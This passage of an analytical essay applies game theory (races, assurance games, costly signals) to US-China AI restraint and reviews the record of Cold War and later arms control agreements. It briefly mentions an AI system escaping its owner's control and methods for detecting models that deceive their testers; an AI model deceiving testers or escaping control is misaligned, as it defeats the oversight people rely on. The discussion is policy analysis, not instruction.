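The repeated game describes governments that choose between keeping a promise and breaking it. Other models cover the race itself, in which each competitor decides how cautious to be. *Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, presents an early one. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

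The teams also differ in enmity, e, which measures how much each dislikes a safe victory by the other. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the second team could overtake it and would think the risk worth taking. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. Halving e doubles the safety level to 0.6. An ideological rival is likely to have a high e, because it expects to suffer under the other side's victory even if the technology works perfectly.

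Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger increases, on average, when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Two teams that learn they are equally capable have reason to drop almost all their precautions. This complicates the case for the US-China dialogue, whose supporters count information among its main benefits. Knowing whether a rival is keeping its word makes cooperation easier in the repeated game, but knowing how advanced its models are can make the race more dangerous. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a test report that proves a laboratory kept its promise also reveals a good deal about what its model can do.

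The 2016 model has no repeated dealings and no agreements, so it cannot be used to judge whether a promise would last. Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) looks for conditions under which cooperation between developers of human-level AI would be stable. Its central assumption is that shared safety work becomes more valuable to each participant as more of them join. This raises the reward for cooperating, and if the effect is strong enough, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the others do. The assumption is plausible for some work, such as methods for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers. It is less plausible where the same research also makes models more useful, since a participant could use the shared results to race ahead.

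In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman doubt that the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. They argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also imply that it would be self-defeating. A system powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage could also escape its owner's control, and a rival that saw such a system coming might attack to stop its development. On this view, a government that understood the danger would prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only out of fear that its rival was racing.

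### When both sides would rather hold back

Game theorists call the situation that Katzke and Futerman describe an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. Changing one payoff in the table is enough to produce this game. Breaking the promise while the rival keeps it would be worth 2 instead of 5, because the winner of the race may lose control of what it has built. A state would then do better by keeping its promise, which is worth 3, as long as its rival did the same. If the rival broke its promise, the state would still do better by breaking its own.

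With these numbers, a government should therefore keep its promise if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to keep its own. If being left behind is a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0, that threshold rises to about 83%. So two governments that sincerely want restraint can still end up racing if neither is confident enough in the other.

Talks help more in an assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an American official who convinces Beijing that the United States will keep its word gives Beijing no reason to keep its own, since cheating an honest partner earns the highest payoff, 5. In an assurance game, the same message removes Beijing's only reason to race, so neither side needs to make threats.

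A government that intends to race would send the same message. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some assurance games, a player who plans to break a promise still gains if the other player keeps theirs. This is true of the payoffs above, where a government that races gets 2 if its rival holds back but only 1 if the rival races too. A promise to hold back is therefore weaker evidence of a government's intentions than it seems.

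In laboratory experiments, talk has increased cooperation more than Aumann's argument suggests. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) had students play an assurance game for money. Without communication, the pairs almost never reached the better outcome, but when both players could first announce their intended move, they nearly always did. David Sally's 1995 review of several decades of experiments found that discussion substantially increased cooperation even in prisoner's dilemmas, where in theory it should have little effect. Perhaps people dislike breaking a promise to someone they have just met. Officials who act for a state and are advised by a security service to expect deception seem less likely to feel this way.

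It is unclear whether Washington thinks it is playing an assurance game. In the November press conference, Trump said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," and gave this as the reason for joint guardrails with Xi, KJZZ reported. That reasoning fits an assurance game. But AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he had argued that winning the competition with China would itself help to deal with the risks. If victory makes the technology safer, there is little reason to prefer restraint over winning. He also told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they were "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd), which suggests he would give up only a little to reduce the danger.

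Talks could change the payoffs. If American and Chinese scientists convinced their leaders that a reckless winner would lose control of its own system, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. This is the best theoretical case for persuasion, but both governments would have to accept the evidence of the danger, and each would have to believe that the other had accepted it too.

### Mistaken accusations

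Real governments misread each other. A power failure at a Chinese data centre might look like an attempt to hide a training run, or American officials might mistake a company's breach for a government decision. If two governments both play tit for tat, one such mistake leads them to punish each other in alternate rounds until another mistake changes the pattern. Over a long period with rare mistakes, each averages 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation, the same average as if both decided each move by tossing a coin.

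Permanent retaliation is worse still, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Suppose an honest government faces a 5% risk each year of a false accusation. Honesty is then worth less, since the government may be punished anyway. At d = 0.9, the probability of catching a real cheat must rise from 11% to about 21%. If cheating yields 20, no detection probability is high enough.

If regular contact lets officials explain enough accidents to reduce false accusations from 5% a year to 1%, the detection needed in the ordinary case falls to about 13%. The officials do not have to like or trust each other, but each side must be able to check the other's explanations, because otherwise a guilty government will offer the same ones.

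Game theorists have also looked for strategies that tolerate mistakes. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) studied a generous form of tit for tat in which a player sometimes cooperates after the other has defected. With the payoffs used here, the player should forgive about one defection in three, because forgiving more would invite exploitation. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that contrition also works well. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without hitting back, which ends the feud. Contrition is probably harder for governments than generosity, because it means admitting a fault to a rival and accepting the penalty.

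### How a government can show that it means it

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built on the assurance game in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his models, some governments are trustworthy and would return cooperation, while others would exploit it, and no government can tell which kind it faces. A trustworthy government can reveal itself with a costly signal, a gesture large enough that a government planning to cheat would not make it even as bait. But if the gesture is too large, even an honest government will not risk it, because a hostile rival could do serious damage by taking advantage.

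Few of the American and Chinese commitments on AI would meet Kydd's standard. Promising to hold a meeting requires little sacrifice, and so did the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons. Letting the other side's experts examine how a laboratory tested its newest model would be more convincing, because a government that was secretly breaking its promises would be reluctant to allow it. But many honest governments would also be reluctant, because the visitors might learn how to build a better model.

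A government can also start small and build up. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He wanted the United States to announce a modest conciliatory step, carry it out on schedule even if Moscow had promised nothing in return, and invite the Soviet Union to respond with a step of its own choosing. Each American step had to be observable to the other side, and none could endanger American security. If Moscow responded, the next step would be larger. If it tried to exploit the gesture, the United States would resist and then try again.

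Osgood's proposal addresses a weakness of tit for tat. Once two governments that only copy each other are both defecting, they will continue until one of them cooperates first. In a 1978 review of laboratory studies, Svenn Lindskold found good support for Osgood's rules, particularly for announcing a step in advance and then carrying it out. President John F. Kennedy did much the same in June 1963, when he stopped American atmospheric nuclear tests for as long as other states refrained from them. A test ban treaty followed within two months, although negotiations had been going on for years.

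For AI, the difficult requirement is that the rival can observe each step. Other countries could tell that nuclear tests had stopped, but they cannot easily tell whether a company has cancelled a training run or moved it to another building. Publishing a dangerous-capability test or notifying the rival before a major release would be easier to observe, so these steps are better candidates for a first move.

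### A long future can make agreement harder

James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future together makes an agreement between governments easier to enforce, as discussed above, but can also make it harder to reach. Governments have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can keep it, and most problems have several possible agreements that favour different sides. If the terms will apply for longer, each side has more reason to hold out for better ones, and they may go years without an agreement.

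The earlier numbers illustrate his point. Suppose a government can accept an agreement worth 3 a year now, or hold out, getting 1 this year and terms worth 3.5 a year from next year. At d = 0.9, holding out is worth 32.5 and accepting is worth 30, so it holds out. At d = 0.5, holding out is worth 4.5 and accepting is worth 6, so it accepts. Its rival can make the same calculation, and if both hold out, neither gets more than 1 a year until they agree.

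A limit on frontier models would raise this problem. An equal limit would favor whichever country was ahead when it took effect, and China would want to catch up first or receive chips in compensation. Vague agreements avoid this argument, which may be one reason the two governments have preferred them.

The best reply to Fearon is that agreements need not last as long as the relationship does. Barbara Koremenos, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), argued that governments uncertain about how an agreement will divide the benefits can limit its duration and plan to renegotiate. A bad bargain that lasts two years is easier to accept than a permanent one. By this argument, regular talks are more useful than a single grand conference because they make renegotiation simpler. But each expiry date also gives either side an easy chance to leave, and a government that doubts the agreement will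 be renewed has more reason to cheat before it expires.

### Promises that are easy to keep

A good record of compliance seems to be the obvious evidence that promises between rivals work. *The New Sovereignty* (Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, 1995) argues that governments keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time. It attributes most breaches to unclear wording or lack of capacity, and argues that governments can deal with them better through discussion than punishment. This is a strong argument for repeated talks.

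George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance with treaties may show only that the treaties are shallow. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they prefer ones that require little beyond what they already intended to do. A deeper agreement would bring larger benefits but also a larger temptation to cheat, so it would need stronger enforcement than the shallow agreements that make up most of the compliance record.

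The formula for secret cheating illustrates their argument. If a government gains nothing by breaking a promise, T − R is zero, and so is the probability of detection needed to sustain the promise. Governments would keep such a promise for decades with no inspectors and no meetings. If T − R is 17, detection must be almost certain. Someone who had studied only promises that are easy to keep might conclude that talks are also enough to sustain the difficult ones.

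Defenders of engagement can answer that shallow agreements sometimes become deep. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than cooperation on research into the ozone layer, but two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to cut the chemicals that were destroying it. Regular meetings and a growing scientific consensus then helped governments tighten the limits. This is a good example of an agreement deepening, but it does not refute Downs and his colleagues, because enforcement grew too. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. Compliance also became cheaper because there were substitutes for the chemicals, while nobody has yet found a comparable substitute for a lead in AI.

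## Which arms control agreements between ideological enemies lasted?

The United States and the Soviet Union each thought the other's political system was illegitimate, but they signed many agreements on dangerous weapons. A few have outlived the Soviet Union by more than thirty years. If the arithmetic of secret cheating is roughly right, the agreements that lasted should be those that required little sacrifice or were easy to check. The record mostly fits, but several agreements ended because a new American president did not want them, which the arithmetic does not account for.

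### Two agreements still in force

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled in his memoir *In Confidence* (1995) that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, which opened that August.

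The hotline agreement requires each side only to keep the line working, and it limits no weapons. Operators check the line by sending each other test messages around the clock. The agreement has no schedule of political meetings, although experts met to agree on a satellite link in 1971 and a fax connection in 1984. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, but Carter did not believe him. The hotline let each side send explanations faster, but gave neither a way to check whether they were true.

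Warships were a more regular source of danger, because crews shadowed each other at close range and aimed their guns at each other for practice. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* describes two serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971. It says the navies then needed only two nine-day sessions to agree, because naval staff kept the discussion practical. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

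The agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships, requires ships shadowing a formation to keep out of its way, and requires the two navies to meet every year to review the past year's incidents. It doesn't need inspectors, because crews from both sides witness every incident.

The annual meetings under the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) continued even when relations were very bad. At the 1980 review, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans refused to attend lavish social events outside the capital. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary IncSea celebrations* (2022). The reviews continued under Ronald Reagan with equally modest hospitality. In June 2016, after several aggressive Russian approaches to American ships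 and aircraft, the two navies reaffirmed the agreement in Naples, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). The U.S. Navy said the two sides skipped the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic.

The agreement's effect on safety at sea is harder to measure. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust began with a lie* (2016) reports that incidents "dropped off substantially" in its first decade. The foundation's review *Incidents at Sea* says that a history of these encounters lists more than 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies from 1972 to 2016, or about seven a year. A count from before 1972 that uses the same definition is hard to find, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The American withdrawal from Vietnam in 1973 may also explain some of the drop, since the U.S. Naval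 Institute's account attributes the earlier incidents partly to the war, which brought the two fleets close together.

The agreement did not stop deliberate collisions either. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, which had entered waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed. But both navies wanted to avoid accidental collisions, and neither gave up anything of military value by agreeing to be careful.

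### Limits that each side checked by satellite

The day after the naval agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two others that did limit weapons. The SALT I interim agreement (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or ABM Treaty, restricted each country to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. American and Soviet scientists had argued for years that one side's missile defences would only encourage the other to build more missiles.

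Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide weapons from them. The two sides took their questions to a new body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Its early record was good. In 1976 the Soviet delegation admitted that its country had fallen behind in dismantling old launchers, and the Soviets finished the work within months. The Americans asked about Soviet air-defence radar tests that looked like missile-defence tests, and the tests stopped. The Soviets objected to shelters that hid American missile silos from their satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

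The compliance disputes under SALT I were mostly over misunderstandings or minor lapses, which neither side had much reason to defend. SALT I did not prevent an arms race, because it limited launchers but not warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union each added thousands of warheads by putting several on each missile. The interim agreement expired in 1977, though both sides went on observing it until Reagan renounced the SALT limits in 1986.

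The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much harder case. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The commission discussed it for years without resolving the dispute.

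Moscow let a group of American congressmen visit the Krasnoyarsk radar site in September 1987 and stopped construction soon afterwards. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar had been an open violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. Later Russian accounts suggest that the planners knew this from the start and chose Krasnoyarsk because building in the far north would have cost more.

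The dispute took six years to resolve, and the commission probably did not resolve it. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons, and Washington had said it would not conclude one until the radar was gone. This linkage worked because Moscow valued the next agreement more than a half-built radar. Regular meetings kept the complaint under discussion until a Soviet leader wanted something in exchange for settling it.

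### With and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development and possession of biological weapons. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had little left to give up, because Nixon had renounced its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention but expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

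In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Less than a year later, at the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States publicly raised its suspicions about the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and repeated that explanation at later meetings. It was 1992 before Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, admitted that the military had caused the deaths.

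The lack of inspections also made it hard for an honest party to prove it was complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was running its own secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991. If many of his colleagues believed the same, some of those cheating thought they were only matching an American programme.

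The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to declared sites. For thirteen years Americans also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Urals, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A joint commission met when either side wanted to raise a problem.

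In the late 1980s, the Soviet government destroyed missiles on schedule under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. It also kept developing germ weapons through Biopreparat, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, at sites that foreign inspectors could not visit. Better relations under Gorbachev can't explain why one treaty held and the other didn't, since he was in power during both programs. Inspection probably explains a good part of the difference, but missiles were also far easier to count than cultures in a fermenter, and the Soviet leadership had decided it could do without the missiles.

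### How the weapons treaties ended

George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left the following June. He wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran, and did not accuse Russia of cheating. The treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, so the exit was legal.

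Russian president Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but continued to deal with Washington. In May 2002 he and President George W. Bush signed a short treaty on nuclear reductions, with weaker monitoring than the 1991 START I treaty. Russia also withdrew from START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. This was a convenient justification for weapons his generals may have wanted anyway, but it shows that an abandoned treaty can remain a grievance for more than 15 years.

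In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Europe. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not settle the dispute, and the treaty ended when the Trump administration withdrew in August 2019. Some American officials also disliked the treaty because it did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the kinds the treaty banned.

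On-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned, and according to American intelligence Russia began developing the missile afterward. The timing suggests a connection, but inspectors might not have caught the missile even if they had stayed, because they had been watching Votkinsk and a different company designed it. American intelligence agencies found it by other means.

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. A joint commission normally met twice a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. Biden extended the treaty for five years soon after taking office in 2021, but the two countries failed to restart inspections. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the treaty's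 numerical limits.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides respect New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). In January 2026 he said, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). Hours after the treaty expired on 5 February, Trump said it had been "badly negotiated" and "is being grossly violated", DW reported. Kiprinform's *Trump rejects Putin offer to extend New START limits after treaty expires* (2026) linked the second complaint to Russia's halt to inspections, which gives it some basis. American opponents of the treaty also argued that it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects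 Putin offer of one year extension of New START deployment* (2026).

### Since New START

The end of New START left the United States and Russia with no legal limits on their strategic weapons. Liang reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. This is a tit-for-tat policy, and without inspections it depends on what each side can learn from satellites and spies. Satellites can be used to count silos, but they are less reliable for determining how many warheads a missile carries.

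No talks on a replacement followed. Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that the two governments had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump called for three-way negotiations with Russia and China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026).

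Trump got a three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no negotiations. He, Xi and Putin issued a four-point "Declaration toward Peace" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The first three points are about reforming the United Nations, producing more refined petroleum and restraining the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration has no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). His aide Yuri Ushakov said later in November that the three countries had not yet planned any consultations on nuclear risks, though their diplomats might arrange some (Life.ru, *Ушаков: Россия, Китай и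 США продолжат обсуждать снижение ядерных рисков*).

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, thinks the declaration is useful but far too little. He points out in the group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that these three powers, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in January 2022, which included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The same five have held a regular formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. Over those sixteen years, China has been enlarging its arsenal, and New START has taken effect and expired.

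The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. The omission is a small sign of movement, but it may not mean much. China has about 620 warheads, and Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* argues that it will not join negotiations until it reaches parity with the United States and Russia.

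The less ambitious agreements have done better. The United States and Russia still carry out Cold War risk-reduction measures, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. These include advance notice of missile launches and two centres that operate day and night. On 11 September 2001, the Americans used their centre to assure Moscow that the alert of US forces was not aimed at Russia. China has few such arrangements with Russia and, apart from some military channels, barely any with the United States. However, it voluntarily warned Washington before two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

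### North Korea and Iran

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, four months after the Clinton administration had considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. North Korea froze its plutonium production. In return, an international consortium would build it two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and the United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze continuously. American and North Korean officials met often but on no fixed schedule.

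North Korea's nuclear freeze lasted eight years. The United States struggled to keep its side of the deal from the start, because Republicans who disliked it won control of Congress weeks after it was signed. Oil arrived late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment from Pakistan and elsewhere to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The Bush administration confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its reactor and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

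Washington and Pyongyang had both partly broken their commitments, and historians still argue about which breach mattered more. In *Hinge Points* (2023), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory who visited North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex several times, argues that Washington was wrong to give up a verified freeze on plutonium, which could have gone into bombs within months, to punish an enrichment programme that was still years from producing one. His technical argument is strong, but it is less clear that Congress would have kept paying for North Korea's oil after learning about the enrichment.

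Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and shipped most of its enriched stock abroad. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. IAEA inspectors had continuous access to the main sites, and a joint commission of all the parties was to meet every three months. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Trump still withdrew the United States in May 2018, because some of the limits would expire within ten to fifteen years and because the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

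In March 2015, while negotiations on the Iran nuclear deal were still going on, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

### Cheating by the rival and reversal in Washington

| Agreement | Main promise | How the parties checked | Regular meetings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Keep a direct line open | Constant test messages | None at political level | Still in use |
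| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Keep warships and aircraft from provoking each other | Crews on both sides witness each incident | Yearly | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspections | Review conferences, roughly every five years | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Freeze missile launchers for five years | Satellites | Commission, at least twice a year | Expired in 1977; informal observance until 1986 |
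| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Almost no missile defences | Satellites | The same commission | Soviet breach at Krasnoyarsk, corrected; US withdrawal in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destroy all medium-range ground-launched missiles | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | Commission, on request | US withdrawal in 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Freeze North Korean plutonium in return for oil and reactors | International inspectors | Frequent but irregular | Collapsed in 2002–03 after North Korean cheating and a halt to the oil |
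| New START, 2010 | No more than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Inspectors until 2020, data exchanges until 2023, satellites | Commission, normally twice a year | Russian suspension in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Limit enrichment in return for sanctions relief | International inspectors | Commission, every three months | US withdrawal in 2018 |

American debates about agreements with adversaries focus on cheating, which the table shows is a real concern, but agreements often survived cheating or ended without it. The Biological Weapons Convention survived the largest violation in the history of arms control, partly because no one could prove it at the time. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated it, and ended when the United States withdrew while Russia was complying. The United States also left the Iran deal while inspectors were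 still confirming that Iran was within its limits.

Four of the nine agreements ended early, and in each case the United States or its partners made the first open break. In the INF and North Korean cases, the other side had cheated first. In the other two, a new American administration judged the agreement a bad one. New START reached its expiry date, but Russia had already stopped inspections, and the United States then turned down an offer to continue the limits informally.

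The cases aren't a fair sample of countries because the United States is a party to all of them. They are bound to include American reversals and to leave out any between other rivals, such as India and Pakistan. America's rivals also changed leaders much less often. Putin was in power when the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all ended. Even so, this record gives a Chinese official as much reason to worry about American elections as an American official has to worry about hidden laboratories.

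The record also contains little evidence that frequent meetings make agreements last. The Iran deal had the most frequent meetings of any agreement in the table, but lasted less than three years before the United States withdrew. The hotline, which has no regular political meetings, has lasted more than sixty years. Talks cleared up misunderstandings under SALT I and at sea, which probably prevented some quarrels, but they didn't persuade a government to keep an agreement it had decided to leave.

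### Talks and good relations arrive together

Even if agreements with frequent meetings had lasted longer, the meetings might not have been the cause. Governments meet more often and sign more agreements when relations are already improving. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, SALT I and the ABM Treaty within two days in May 1972, at the height of détente. The Helsinki Final Act, an accord on European security and human rights, also came out of détente. The INF Treaty was signed after Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons, came to power. A study that compared years with many meetings to years with few would therefore find more cooperation in the years with many, even if the meetings achieved nothing.

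Two recent sets of nuclear talks stopped when they might have been most useful. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States held three meetings of its strategic stability dialogue with Russia under Biden, then broke off the dialogue after the invasion of Ukraine. China held one round of nuclear talks with the United States, in November 2023, and then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

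States also choose which agreements to sign, so those that sign may be the ones that would have complied anyway. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined this using a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict certain international payments. Earlier research by Beth Simmons had found that governments that made this commitment complied far more than others. When von Stein accounted for the conditions that led governments to sign, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a real effect remained when they matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed. Payment rules differ greatly from limits on nuclear weapons, but arms control has too few cases for a similar test.

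With so few cases, the best evidence comes from agreements that cannot be attributed to improving relations. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the Agreed Framework came soon after a war scare, so hostility does not rule out agreement and may even encourage it. The naval reviews are more useful evidence because they continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Reagan's first term and the Russian annexation of Crimea. The agreement requires the navies to meet every year, whereas the strategic stability dialogue and the Chinese nuclear talks depended on little more than a decision to hold them. This requirement probably helped the reviews last, as did leaving them to officers who had to sail near each other whatever disputes their governments had.

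### What happens when leaders change

Statistical research on leadership change mostly concerns alliances and international organisations, because there are enough of them to analyse. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that after a leader came to power with a different base of support from the previous one, as when a party of landowners replaces a party of workers, non-democracies became more likely to violate their alliances. They found no comparable effect in democracies.

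By that finding, the United States should be the more dependable partner, yet it withdrew from both the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal. One explanation is that an American president who abandons an ally usually faces opposition in both parties, while one who abandons a deal with Iran pleases many voters. Another is that most of the alliances in the study date from before American foreign policy became as partisan as it is now.

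In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 international organisations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals from them. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when an important member had already left, and that nationalism was not the main driver. This suggests that a change of leader matters mainly when it changes what the country wants. Ideological rivals start with very different preferences, so their agreements can withstand less further divergence.

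An agreement's legal form may also affect how well it survives an election. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compared American agreements that the Senate had approved as treaties, by a two-thirds vote, with those that rested on ordinary legislation. The treaties lasted longer, perhaps partly because presidents choose the harder route for promises they already expect to last. Presidents left the ABM and INF treaties without asking the Senate for permission, even though it had approved both. But those treaties still lasted much longer than the Iran deal, which had neither a treaty's status nor a law behind it.

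A change of leader can also rescue an agreement. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argue that states often hold a breach against the leader who committed it, so a successor can restore cooperation. Gorbachev gave up a radar that his predecessors had built and defended. Trump had not agreed to extend New START, but Biden completed the extension in February 2021, two weeks into his presidency and two days before the treaty would have expired.

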